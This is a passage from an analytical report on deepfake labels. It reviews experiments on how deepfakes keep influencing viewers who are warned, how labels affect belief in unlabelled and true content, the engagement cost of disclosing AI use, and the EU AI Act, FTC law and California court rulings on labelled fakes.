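The first two experiments, on Americans, used a one-minute video of John Carter, a fictional local official. He sits in a bar, apparently unaware of the camera, and admits to taking a bribe. He asks what the point is of a job like his "if you can't take the odd bribe", according to the transcript in Clark and Lewandowsky's *Seeing is Believing*. The researchers filmed an actor, then made a deepfake by swapping in another actor's face. For a control group, they played the original recording with slot-machine noise over the incriminating words.

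Before watching the deepfake, some participants read a specific warning that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others read only a generic reminder that deepfakes exist. Both warnings briefly explained the term. After the video, everyone rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), and explained their rating in their own words. The midpoint was labelled "impossible to say", the sensible answer for someone whose only evidence is a fake.

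The third experiment, conducted with people in Britain, used a fully AI-generated video in which a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confesses that somebody saw her eating a burger. It had no control group that watched the video without the confession.

The table gives the share of participants who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Experiment and video | No warning | Generic warning | Specific warning |
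|---|---|---|---|
| 1: deepfake of Carter | Not tested | Not tested | 53.3% |
| 1: Carter's confession drowned out | 12.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| 2: deepfake of Carter | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| 2: genuine recording of Carter | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| 2: Carter's confession drowned out | 10.4% | Not tested | Not tested |
| 3: deepfake of Palmer | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| 3: genuine recording of Palmer | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

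The specific warning clearly helped. In the second experiment, the deepfake raised the average guilt rating 2.43 points above the control group's without the warning and 0.91 points with it, a reduction of a little over 60 per cent. But across the three experiments, 84 of the 159 people who received a specific warning (53 per cent) still relied on the deepfake. In the first experiment, warned viewers also thought Carter less suitable for public office than the control group did.

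Some participants didn't believe the warning, so their answers can't show whether a fake keeps influencing people who know it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore looked separately at those who accepted that the video was fake. Of these, 53.8 per cent still relied on it in the first experiment, 44.7 per cent in the second (a figure that pools people who saw either warning) and 50 per cent in the third.

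Even these figures may slightly overstate continued influence, because anyone who rated the video as "maybe" a deepfake counted as accepting that it was fake. A person who thinks a confession is probably fake but might be real has some reason to suspect the man.

The generic reminder lowered guilt ratings about as much as the specific warning did, but it did not make people more likely to think the video was a deepfake. Warnings may lower guilt ratings partly by making people more cautious about judging anyone guilty, whatever they think of the clip.

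### Judging the man or judging the story

Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the task's framing may partly explain the result. Carter is a fictional character in a fake video inside a fictional scenario, so participants could have understood the question about his guilt in two ways.

Some participants may have imagined a world in which Carter exists and somebody has faked his confession. In that case, the confession is not evidence, and "impossible to say" is the right answer. Others may have treated the clip as a story, like a film, in which Carter's confession establishes that he took the bribe. For them, "deepfake" would describe only how the clip was made, so answering "guilty" would not be a mistake.

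Reading the task as a film could explain the whole result if about 47 per cent of participants did so. This assumes that they all answered "guilty" and that everyone else did so only as often as the control group in the first experiment, 12 per cent (0.47 + 0.53 × 0.12 ≈ 0.53). That is a lot of people, but not an absurd number when the clip was almost everything they knew about Carter. If a quarter of participants read it as a film, about 38 per cent of the rest would have relied on the fake, still three times the control group's rate.

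In the first and third experiments together, 52 per cent of the warned viewers who accepted that the video was fake relied on it, against 58 per cent of those who didn't accept it. The closeness of these rates makes the film reading more plausible, because people weighing a video as evidence should rely on it much more when they think it may be real, while people following a story need not. The groups are small, though, so the experiments could have missed a real difference.

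Clark and Lewandowsky reply that participants' written explanations engaged with the evidence and showed no confusion about the fiction. This is weaker support than it seems, because one of the explanations they quote, "He admitted that he took the money", is what somebody would write on either reading. They also defend the use of fiction on the grounds that people readily judge film characters guilty. People do, but that is also the reason to doubt that participants who judged someone guilty here were making an error.

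### Larger experiments with a fuller story

Spearing and colleagues, including Clark and Lewandowsky, ran two follow-ups, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants first read a 399-word briefing about a hit-and-run accident, with statements from a witness, someone close to the victim, and a local politician, Christian Whittaker, who complained about the road. Most then watched a deepfake of a woman on a podcast claiming she had seen Whittaker driving the car. The control group saw no video.

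The warning was blunter than an ordinary AI label. Viewers read that the clip had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was therefore "likely to be false". The warning stayed on screen alone for at least five seconds. It lowered the guilt ratings in both experiments, but every warned group still rated Whittaker guiltier than the control group did.

The researchers also tried discrediting the woman in the video. A voiceover introduced her either as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions or as a respected doctor. Even together, the fraud introduction and the warning cut the video's effect by only about half, compared with the doctor version shown without a warning.

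The film reading is harder to defend here. The clip was plainly one item among several in a larger story, and the story had an obvious gap because nobody knew who was driving. Warned viewers who still suspected Whittaker may have been filling that gap. But Whittaker is fictional too, and a claim that is "likely" false could still be true, so some of the remaining suspicion may have been reasonable.

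### Real politicians

Michael Hameleers and three colleagues avoided the problem of fiction by using politicians whom participants already knew. Their paper, *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), covers experiments in the United States and the Netherlands. According to Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026), more than 3,000 adults answered three surveys over about a week in 2021 and watched either a genuine political address or a deepfake. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the people who stormed the Capitol. In the Dutch one, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, gave an anti-immigrant speech.

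Viewers in both countries found the deepfakes far less believable than the real speeches, but their opinion of the politicians fell anyway. Some participants read a point-by-point fact-check straight after the video, which made them believe it even less but did not repair the politician's reputation. General advice beforehand on spotting false news had almost no effect.

Ratings fell most among the politician's supporters, perhaps because opponents' ratings had little room to drop. Among the Americans, watching the video twice lowered ratings further without making the claims more believable, which fits an explanation based on feeling better than one based on familiarity and belief. Ratings had mostly recovered by the end of the week.

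Petrova reports the direction of these changes but not their size, and in a sample this large even a slight fall in support could be statistically significant. The averages also don't show who changed their minds. If most viewers rejected the Pelosi video and a minority believed it, the minority alone could have lowered the average opinion of her. The fact-check result is harder to explain this way, since fact-checks reduced belief and should therefore have reduced the damage too.

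Corrections worked better in other experiments. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested fake videos of sex, corruption and prejudice scandals on 2,085 people. The videos substantially damaged reputations, but journalists' fact-checks reduced the damage. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), homemade deepfakes of political scandals planted false memories and in some cases cut reported voting intention by up to 20 per cent. In a follow-up with 300 people, the researchers explained the deception afterwards and found no lasting change in beliefs or memories.

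Dan found that text-only fakes did not cause the harm that videos did, but in the other study, the homemade deepfakes were not consistently more effective than plain text. If text can do as much damage, vivid pictures can't fully explain why fakes keep influencing people who know they are fake.

### From a laboratory warning to a label in a feed

Participants in these experiments had to view warnings that were much stronger than the labels people see online and that usually explained what a deepfake is.

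The difference could be large. Suppose only one viewer in five had looked at the specific warning in Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, the rough estimate given earlier for Instagram, and the rest had reacted like unwarned viewers. About 79 per cent would then have relied on the deepfake (0.2 × 47.1 + 0.8 × 86.5 ≈ 78.6), compared with 47.1 per cent of viewers given the warning and 86.5 per cent of those given none.

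Laboratory questions about guilt may exaggerate the harm in other ways. Participants knew almost nothing else about Carter, and they answered within minutes of watching him. A voter knows a real candidate's party and record, hears from other people, and may not vote for weeks. An effect that fades within a week would hardly matter months before an election, though it could matter a good deal the day before a close one. The American and Dutch results also suggest that the voters most affected are the candidate's own supporters, whose votes the candidate could lose.

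It is uncertain how far any of this applies to satire, just as Clark and Lewandowsky doubted whether earlier findings on satirical deepfakes applied to serious ones. A viewer who learns that the mayor clip is a joke also learns why it exists, which may supply the explanation that a bare "deepfake" warning leaves out. That would be another reason to prefer "Satire: this mayor does not exist" to "AI-generated", but nobody seems to have tested it against a fake confession.

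### Harms that a perfect label would leave

If every viewer saw, understood and believed the label, most frauds would fail. An employee who knows that a video of the chief executive asking for a transfer is fake has no reason to send the money.

Some viewers would probably still think worse of a real mayor after watching a deepfake of him confessing, even if they knew it was fake, although the evidence doesn't establish how many or for how long. Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that regulators should consider removing or prohibiting deepfakes as well as labelling them. Their results support this more strongly for malicious fakes of real people than for deepfakes in general, since a fictional mayor has no reputation to damage.

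A label would help the people shown in sexual deepfakes least, because these hurt them even when nobody is fooled. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) audited 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union and linked 138 women (about one in fourteen) and nine men (about one in five hundred) to deepfake pornography. One of the most prolific sites for such videos, now closed, was called MrDeepFakes, so its visitors almost certainly knew the videos were fake.

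## How labels affect unlabelled content, true content and the people who disclose

Labelling some content also makes people find unlabelled content more authentic, which is called the implied authenticity effect. A viewer who has scrolled past three clips marked "AI-generated" may take an unmarked fourth clip for a genuine recording. That inference is unreliable when platforms leave fakes unlabelled, and Rijsbosch and colleagues found platform labels on only a third of the deepfakes in their risk sample.

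### How much credibility unlabelled posts gain

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts in Instagram's style. Six used real news photographs, and six used images made or altered with AI, such as one of Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in a boxing ring. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images, chosen at random, were labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether each event had really happened, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1.

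Both labels lowered ratings of the images that carried them by about 0.09 (0.27 standard deviations). Among people who had seen labels, ratings of unlabelled images rose by 0.019 (0.057 standard deviations), about a fifth of the size of the drop for labelled images. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the rise runs from 0.006 to 0.031, so the effect is small and probably real.

Part of that rise was harmless because it came from people believing real photographs, whose ratings went up by 0.024. Ratings of unlabelled AI images rose by 0.011, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that their experiment was not large enough to establish whether the rise differed between real and AI images. Their participants were also young, with an average age of 31 and only four over 64, and skilled with the internet.

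An older experiment on fact-checking found a similar pattern. As Pawelczyk and colleagues recount, Pennycook and three co-authors put warnings on some false headlines in 2020 and found that people then rated the headlines without warnings as slightly more accurate. That gain was about a third as large as the drop for headlines with warnings. But Altay and Gilardi tested whether AI labels on some headlines had an effect on unlabelled headlines and found none.

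Labels reduce overall belief in fakes only if platforms label enough of them. Suppose platforms label a share *c* of all fakes, and the rating of every unlabelled fake rises by the full 0.019. The average rating of a fake then changes by −0.091*c* + 0.019(1 − *c*), which is negative whenever *c* is above about 17 per cent. At 33 per cent coverage, the average falls by about 0.017. On these figures, labelling a third of fakes is better than labelling none, and wider coverage is better still.

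The result is different for people who set out to deceive, because they remove labels more often. If only 10 per cent of their fakes kept a label, the average rating of those fakes would rise by 0.008. With the lower estimate for AI images, 0.011, the rise would be less than 0.001. Labelling would then make little difference to deceivers, and at worst would help them slightly.

### True claims and real photographs

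In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues studied a wider range of posts. In April 2025 they asked 1,354 people, half in the United States and half in the European Union, to judge the claims in 24 news-like posts. Each post paired a true or false claim with an AI-made or human-made image, and there were six posts of each combination. A control group saw no labels, and a second group saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image. For the last group, a third of the images were wrongly labelled or wrongly left unlabelled.

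The researchers wanted to know whether labels would make people think harder about all the claims or just treat a label as a sign of falsehood. The results fit the second. Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9 per cent of the time when the image had a label and 82.1 per cent when it didn't. For two other kinds of post, people who saw labels in the feed did worse than the control group.

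| Claim and image | Change in correct judgements when the feed contained labels |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI-made image | About 3 percentage points better |
| True claim, AI-made image | About 5 points worse |
| False claim, human-made image | About 3 points worse |
| True claim, human-made image | No clear change |

(The changes follow from the coefficients of the published statistical model and are approximate.)

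Overall, labels made participants slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. The control group averaged 0.47 and the groups shown labels averaged 0.41 on a measure of this ability where zero means guessing. The difference only just reached statistical significance, and it depends on the mix of posts. True claims with realistic AI images made up a quarter of the posts, and the researchers had to create them by rewriting the captions of false posts because they couldn't find enough real examples. If such posts are rare, treating "AI-generated" as a warning sign is a fairly good rule of thumb and does viewers little harm.

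That could change as more publishers illustrate accurate stories with AI. The teacher whose AI animation shows medical data correctly would then lose credibility by labelling it as AI-generated.

False claims with real photographs are already common, such as an old flood picture posted as if it were taken this morning. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that people may trust the platform to label all false content, or that AI labels may draw their attention away from older kinds of deception. In Koltermann (2026), *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth*, Höltervennhoff favours something like the second explanation and observes that public warnings concentrate on AI although misinformation is much older.

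The instructions may have encouraged this mistake. The researchers told people in the label groups that the platform had a system for labelling images that might be AI-generated. Many social media users have never heard of such a system, and some of the 18 people in the researchers' focus groups hadn't either. A person who doesn't know that labels exist, or never notices one, can't draw any conclusion from a missing label. This lack of awareness makes the labels' direct benefit smaller in a real feed than in the experiment, and it may make the spillover smaller too.

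Participants relied on the labels even though they doubted them. In the group whose labels were all correct, 67.3 per cent thought some AI images were unlabelled. Yet about three-quarters of the people who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms.

Wrong labels do the most damage when they are applied to genuine evidence. When Clark and Lewandowsky put their deepfake warning on the genuine recording of John Carter's confession, fewer viewers relied on the recording. Such a label could help a real mayor who was filmed taking a bribe. Focus group participants also worried about wrong labels on photographs of the Holocaust and the 11 September attacks, and about platforms marking artists' own work as AI-made. Meta replaced its "Made with AI" label with "AI Info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their images.

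### What a fake gains when its label is gone

If someone crops the label off the mayor clip and posts the copy in a feed where many other clips have labels, the copy loses its warning, and the labels on the other clips may make it seem more credible.

Neither experiment directly demonstrates this second gain. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested for it and got the uncertain figure of 0.011. Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to fall for an unlabelled AI image when other images have labels. But they compared participants who saw some AI images without labels with participants who saw every AI image labelled. This shows that people are more likely to fall for a fake without a label than with one, but not that they are more likely to fall for it than they would be on a platform with no labels.

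The result for misleading photographs is better evidence, though indirect. Belief in them rose by about three points when other posts carried labels. Viewers cannot tell a convincing, unlabelled AI fake from a photograph, so labels on other posts should make them more likely to believe the fake too. The median deepfake in the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues had 160,000 viewers. A three-point rise would mean nearly 5,000 more of them believed it, if they all noticed labels as readily as people in the experiment.

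Labels for genuine content might reduce the problem. In the fact-checking experiment, the spillover disappeared when the researchers also marked some headlines as "Verified", presumably because an unmarked headline then looked unchecked instead of approved. YouTube has a similar notice, "Captured with a camera", for videos whose signed metadata confirms that a camera recorded them. However, most genuine videos have no such metadata, so viewers who expected the notice would doubt many real recordings.

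### The price of disclosing

Honest creators also lose engagement when they disclose AI use, according to Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026) in the *Journal of Consumer Research*. They ran eight experiments and analysed behaviour on TikTok after the platform introduced its disclosure policy. *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*, from the marketing newsletter Science Says, puts the TikTok sample at 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts. Posts with a disclosure received 7 to 8 per cent fewer likes and about 7 per cent less engagement overall.

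The TikTok figures alone would not prove that disclosure caused the penalty, since creators who disclose may make less appealing videos. The experiments make that explanation much less likely. In them, people assumed that a creator who disclosed had put in less effort, and so felt less connected to that creator, which may explain the penalty. The penalty disappeared when the disclosure named a tool that sounded demanding to use, such as Photoshop's neural filters.

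Gamage and colleagues found no clear loss of engagement from labels, but researchers at Copenhagen Business School found a drop. According to Sørensen, who reported on their work for the school, the drop was largest for content that appeals to the emotions. Platforms earn money from engagement, so they too have a reason to keep labels small.

Disclosure can also reduce trust in the person who discloses. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on people and organisations that admitted to using AI, and the admission lowered trust in all of them. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that, in these experiments, students trusted a professor 16 per cent less after learning that AI had helped with grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and milder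 wording, such as a note that a human had checked the output, did not prevent the loss.

The penalty was larger still when somebody else exposed the AI use, which gives people one selfish reason to disclose if the risk of exposure is high enough. Suppose a creator loses an amount of trust *d* by disclosing and *e* by being exposed. Staying silent then loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below *d*/*e*. If exposure lost a creator twice as much trust as disclosure, for example, the creator would do better to stay silent unless the chance of exposure were above 50 per cent. For most people posting AI content, the chance is probably far lower, given how many deepfakes the platforms leave unlabelled.

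Creators seem to understand this, judging by two interviews described in *Unspectacular Feed*. One creator, who made finance and economics posts for an Instagram magazine, had used AI to stretch images to fit a layout and had not disclosed it. The researchers report that this creator thought the edits too minor to mention and feared that viewers would see the label, assume AI had made the whole post, and scroll past. The other recalled a backlash against an animator who had used AI only to adjust colours. Two interviews are weak evidence about creators in general, but the fear matches what Carney and colleagues measured.

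Honest creators lose likes and trust when they label their content, while a swindler who leaves the label off loses neither unless somebody catches them. The honest creators' labels may also make the swindler's unlabelled clip slightly more believable. If enough honest creators respond by disclosing less, labels will cover a smaller share of AI content, and viewers will be able to infer even less from a missing label.

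Disclosure may do satirists little harm. Focus group participants in a study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues said AI could make a good impression in humorous images, and an audience that came for a joke about AI fakery will not mind learning that AI was involved. The penalty for other creative work seems hard to reduce. An abstract reprinted by National Affairs reports that people rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had written it or helped write it, and that several interventions designed to soften the effect failed.

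Adding detail to a disclosure may help or hurt. Carney and colleagues found that evidence of effort reduced the loss of engagement, so the satirist might gain by adding "written and edited by hand over two weeks". But *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a study of news readers, found a trade-off between readers' wish for more transparency and their trust in AI-assisted articles. About two-thirds of participants preferred the detailed version. The study also found that some disclosures did not reduce trust.

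### Could a label license a worse fake?

Disclosure might also change what people make. No published experiment appears to have tested this for AI content, so the argument rests on an analogy with advisers who have a conflict of interest, such as brokers who earn commission on what they recommend.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest could give more biased advice than those who did not, and that clients discounted the advice too little. They suggested that advisers may exaggerate strategically because they expect clients to discount what they say. Advisers may also feel morally licensed, or entitled to push their own interest because they have been honest about the conflict. Moore, quoted in iMediaEthics' *Do Disclosures of Conflicts of Interest Make Matters Worse?*, said that people who have behaved honestly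 feel "licensed to indulge in being a little bit bad". The same researchers examined both mechanisms further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

Both explanations could plausibly apply to AI content. A campaign that has to label its attack ad could make the fake more shocking to compensate for the label. A user who would hesitate to fabricate a real politician's confession might go ahead if it were labelled "AI-generated", especially if a usage policy allowed such content only with a label. The user's sense of licence would then come partly from the policy itself.

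The analogy with conflict-of-interest disclosure is weakest for satirists, who don't want anyone to believe the clips they label, whereas an adviser who discloses a commission still wants the client to follow the advice. A label can also reveal much more than a disclosed commission does. The client still has to guess how far the commission distorted the advice, but a viewer who reads "this mayor does not exist" knows that the mayor's confession is worthless as evidence. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. A well-worded label can easily make it that clear that a clip is fake, even though such clarity is unrealistic for a doctor's advice.

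Reputation may also restrain people who disclose. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran an experiment in which agents told clients what jars of coins were worth and had a reason to inflate the value of a particular jar. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make such conflicts of interest worse, but may be unnecessary where agents have to compete for clients. A satirist with a regular audience also has a reputation to lose, unlike an anonymous account set up a week before an election.

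Even a mild licensing effect could matter if few viewers notice labels. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, the specific warning cut the deepfake's effect on guilt ratings to about 37 per cent of its unwarned size. If every viewer read the warning, a creator would have to make the fake about 2.7 times as damaging to cancel the benefit. If only one in five read it, the average effect would be about 87 per cent of its unwarned size (0.2 × 0.37 + 0.8 ≈ 0.87), and making the fake just 14 per cent more damaging would cancel the benefit.

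## When the law accepts a label as a cure for deception

Few laws treat a label as a complete defence for a misleading fake. The EU's AI Act requires a label on deepfakes, but whether a deepfake is legal depends on other laws. Under US consumer law, the test is whether an advertisement misleads people despite its label. Some US states exempt labelled fakes from their election laws, but in 2025 a federal court struck down California's version, partly because the compulsory label burdened satirists too much.

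### Who must label under the AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI output and deployers to label deepfakes. Both duties began on 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to meet the marking duty. Deployers had no such extension, though deepfakes made before 2 August need no label. Providers must also make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026).

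The exemption for personal use doesn't cover activity that brings in regular income, which the European Commission counts as professional. A satirist whose channel earns advertising money every month must therefore label the mayor clip, while a hobbyist who posts it need not. A professional satirist in Ohio has the same duty, because the guidelines treat posting on the open internet as authorising distribution in the EU.

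The duty to label falls on the deployer, the person or organisation that used the AI system to make the deepfake. People who only pass on others' content are not deployers, so a stranger who crops the label off the mayor clip and reposts it does not break Article 50. Deployers who fail to label can be fined up to €15 million or, for companies, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover if that is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures.

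The Act requires a disclosure on AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a competent person has reviewed its substance, including the facts, and somebody takes legal responsibility for publishing it. This exception doesn't cover deepfakes, so a newspaper must label a deepfake video even if its editor has checked and approved it.

### How noticeable an EU label must be

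Article 50 requires the disclosure to be "clear and distinguishable" and to reach people by the time they first see the content. The European Commission judges this by how people encounter the label in practice, so a notice is not clear if they can easily overlook it under normal conditions or if it is hidden under layers of menus. The notice must also be easy to understand, including for children if they are likely to be watching.

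"First exposure" means each viewer's own first exposure, so a label that only the earliest viewers saw is not enough. A notice in the opening seconds is also not enough if people are likely to start watching partway through, and the deployer should repeat it where possible. Paul, Weiss adds that the Code of Practice requires labels to stay visible for long enough and, where possible, to be part of the content.

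A deployer who relies on a platform's labelling tool could break these rules. The guidelines allow deployers to use such a tool if it produces a clear and distinguishable disclosure. But Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 40 per cent of Instagram's AI labels were visible only after a click. A film studio that used Instagram's tool as instructed and got one of those labels would probably not have complied.

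The guidelines do not specify how many viewers have to notice a label. In the mock Facebook feed that Jost and colleagues built, most students never looked at the advertising label, although it was on screen the whole time. A regulator could reasonably conclude that people "easily overlook" such a label, but a publisher could reply that it was plainly visible to anyone who looked. The publisher's interpretation would make the rule much weaker.

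*European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) lists the lighter duty for evidently satirical and artistic works among the Code's commitments, but even these works need a clear disclosure. When a work both informs and entertains, the guidelines prioritise its informative side and require the ordinary label. A comedy programme that puts a deepfake into a real news report could therefore lose the lighter treatment.

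The Act applies a lighter duty to works that are "evidently" "artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous". The word "evidently" is meant to exclude people who only pretend to be making art, but Zolynski (2026), in *Deepfakes and Transparency Obligations*, worries that "analogous" could let many of them qualify anyway.

### What remains illegal with a label

A deployer who follows all these rules has complied only with Article 50. Recital 137, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that meeting the transparency duties does not make a system or its output lawful. In paragraph 96 of the guidelines, the European Commission applies this to content reported to a platform, saying that a label "should not influence" the decision on whether the content is illegal. Its examples are a labelled image that may show child sexual abuse and one that may infringe a trademark.

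If the mayor in the satirist's clip is a real person and reports it, the platform has to judge the clip under laws such as those on defamation and image rights, and cannot count compliance with the AI Act in the satirist's favour. The satirist also needs a legal basis under data protection law for using the mayor's face and voice. Satire can carry a less intrusive label, but it must still respect the mayor's rights.

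Under the guidelines, a label doesn't by itself make content legal, but courts can still consider it if the other law makes it relevant. For example, a court deciding whether an advertisement is misleading will want to know what consumers understood, and a prominent label is evidence of that.

Other laws therefore have to address most of the harm from deepfakes. Zolynski observes that the AI Act regulates most deepfakes only through transparency, and that Article 5, which lists banned AI practices, did not mention them when the EU adopted the Act in 2024. France made it a crime that year to publish synthetic intimate images without consent. Experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky suggest that a fake can damage someone's reputation even among viewers who accept that it is fake, so a law that requires only a label leaves some of the harm in place.

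### What the Code of Practice asks of AI companies

The voluntary Code of Practice explains how companies can meet these duties. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to Paul, Weiss. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents EU member states, have judged it adequate. Companies that don't sign must show regulators that their own methods work.

The Act requires marks to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as technology allows. According to the Code, in most cases "no single marking technique suffices" to meet all four requirements. Providers who sign the Code must therefore mark images, audio and video with at least digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. IPTC (2026) points out that only the C2PA standard currently fits the Code's description of signed metadata, although the Code never names it.

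The marking rules are weaker for text. Ordinary text can't carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough, and passages of up to 200 tokens (about 150 words) need no mark. A fabricated quotation from a politician is usually much shorter than that, so one of the easiest fakes to make and spread is usually exempt.

The Code also requires signatories to forbid users, in their terms or documentation, from intentionally removing or tampering with metadata marks. In the same clause, signatories recognise that "downstream compliance and enforcement cannot be guaranteed". Companies that release open-source systems need only tell users that leaving the marks in place is good practice. The clause covers only metadata, so it does not protect a caption that a satirist types across a video.

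Signatories also promise not to sell or promote tools for defeating the marks. The promise will not stop the websites that removed Sora's logo within days of its release, since they have no reason to sign. The Code's fallback is software that recognises AI content after its marks have been removed, but the European Commission leaves its use optional because the technology was not mature enough when the Code appeared.

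Signatories must also provide a detector, free for nearly all users, that lets people check content for the company's marks. For these hidden marks, the European Commission interprets "first exposure" as the moment when somebody opens the detector to check a file. A provider can therefore comply fully even if nobody ever checks. This division of labour makes sense when a deployer is responsible for informing ordinary viewers, but no deployer has that duty when a hobbyist posts the mayor clip.

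### The net impression in US consumer law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, set out its test in the *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983). A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances, and if it concerns something likely to affect their choices. The FTC judges an advertisement by its net impression, meaning what people take away from the whole advertisement. Accurate small print may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline.

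The FTC can treat a practice as deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers. If a seller aims an advertisement at a particular group, such as children, the FTC considers how that group would understand it.

*FTC v. Cyberspace.com*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2006, shows that a true disclosure can do little to prevent deception. The company posted cheques, usually for $3.50, to small businesses and individuals. Small print on the back stated that depositing the cheque meant agreeing to pay for internet access. About 225,000 recipients deposited one, and the company began adding monthly charges to their telephone bills. Fewer than 1 per cent of them logged on.

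The court held that the mailing was deceptive despite the small print, because it looked like a refund or a rebate and the recipients' behaviour suggested they hadn't known they were buying anything. The disclosure was accurate, and nobody had removed it, since it was physically attached to the cheque.

The FTC has applied the same reasoning to advertisements that look like something else. Its *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015) covers articles that readers may not recognise as paid, even if everything in them is true. The disclosure must reach readers before they engage with the article, because learning the truth later does not undo the deception that got their attention. When Amazeen and Wojdynski tested such articles with labels, few readers recognised them as advertising. Under the FTC's test, a seller could not defend an article that misled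 readers in this way simply by showing that it was labelled.

A company might sell diet pills with a video of an AI-generated woman who says she lost 20 kilograms. An "AI-generated" label might tell viewers that the woman isn't real, but they could still believe that the pills work that well. The FTC would consider that belief too, so the label would not stop a false claim about the pills from being deceptive.

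This test is the strictest on weak labels, but it applies to commerce and doesn't ordinarily cover a satirist's joke about a mayor or a campaign's attack on an opponent. Political speech has much stronger constitutional protection in the United States, and election laws that rely on labels have conflicted with that protection.

### Election laws that exempt labelled fakes

Some American states restrict deceptive election deepfakes but let people publish them with a disclosure. Washington State's 2023 law, for example, gives the sponsor of a synthetic election advertisement a defence if the advertisement carries a notice that the material "has been manipulated". Such laws are the closest legal parallel to the exceptions in AI companies' policies, because the label makes otherwise forbidden content permissible.

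California passed a similar law, AB 2839, in September 2024. According to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, it banned people from knowingly and maliciously distributing certain deceptive election material in the 120 days before an election and, in some cases, for 60 days afterwards. The ban covered realistic fakes of candidates that were likely to damage their reputation or electoral prospects. Satire was exempt only if it carried a notice, in a required format, that it had been "manipulated for purposes of satire or parody".

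Christopher Kohls, who had made an AI parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement, sued on the day the governor signed the law. The satirical website The Babylon Bee later joined the case. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found them entitled to a permanent injunction.

California argued that the law didn't threaten satirists, because parody doesn't pretend to be an authentic recording. Judge John Mendez disagreed, because ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for real ones, and the state itself had said earlier in the case that a voter could have believed the Harris parody. He accepted that political deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them, but the law failed because of the means it used.

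One of those means was the label. Under US law, forcing people to speak can violate free speech, as silencing them can, and the District Court applied its strictest test, which requires the least restrictive means available. The required notice would have filled the whole screen in many videos. The judge wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". He cited an earlier appeal ruling against a warning that would have taken up 20 per cent of an advertisement, and noted that even an accurate, uncontroversial notice fails if it is too burdensome.

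This conflicts with the evidence on whether people notice labels. Small labels preserve the satirist's work, but most viewers miss them, and a label too big to miss may be unconstitutional. A state also cannot easily prove that a large label is worth the burden, because even with the larger label in a red box that Amazeen and Wojdynski tested, about nine in ten readers did not recognise the advertising.

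The District Court thought California had neglected less restrictive alternatives, such as fact-checking, public education and tools that flag misleading posts. It mentioned Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections, and the chatbot Grok. Grok is a poor example because it rarely recognised Sora videos without the visible logo in NewsGuard's test. California's expert had also warned that deepfakes spread too fast for corrections to catch up. But the strictest test requires the state to prove that the alternatives would fail, and the judge found that California hadn't proved this.

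The ruling leaves room for some labelling laws. AB 2839 had other serious defects. It let anyone who received a deceptive fake sue, not only the candidate it harmed, and it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that flattered one. The judge also found it unconstitutionally vague. A law that required a modest label only on paid campaign advertisements would be easier to defend. But the judge applied the strictest test to compulsory disclosure in non-commercial speech generally, so even a small label would still need a strong justification. The ruling is a trial court's decision, so it does not bind courts in other states.

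Mendez had struck down a companion law, AB 2655, earlier that month. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) describes it as requiring social media platforms to remove candidate deepfakes that users reported close to an election, while Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025) describes it as a labelling requirement. Mendez ruled that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

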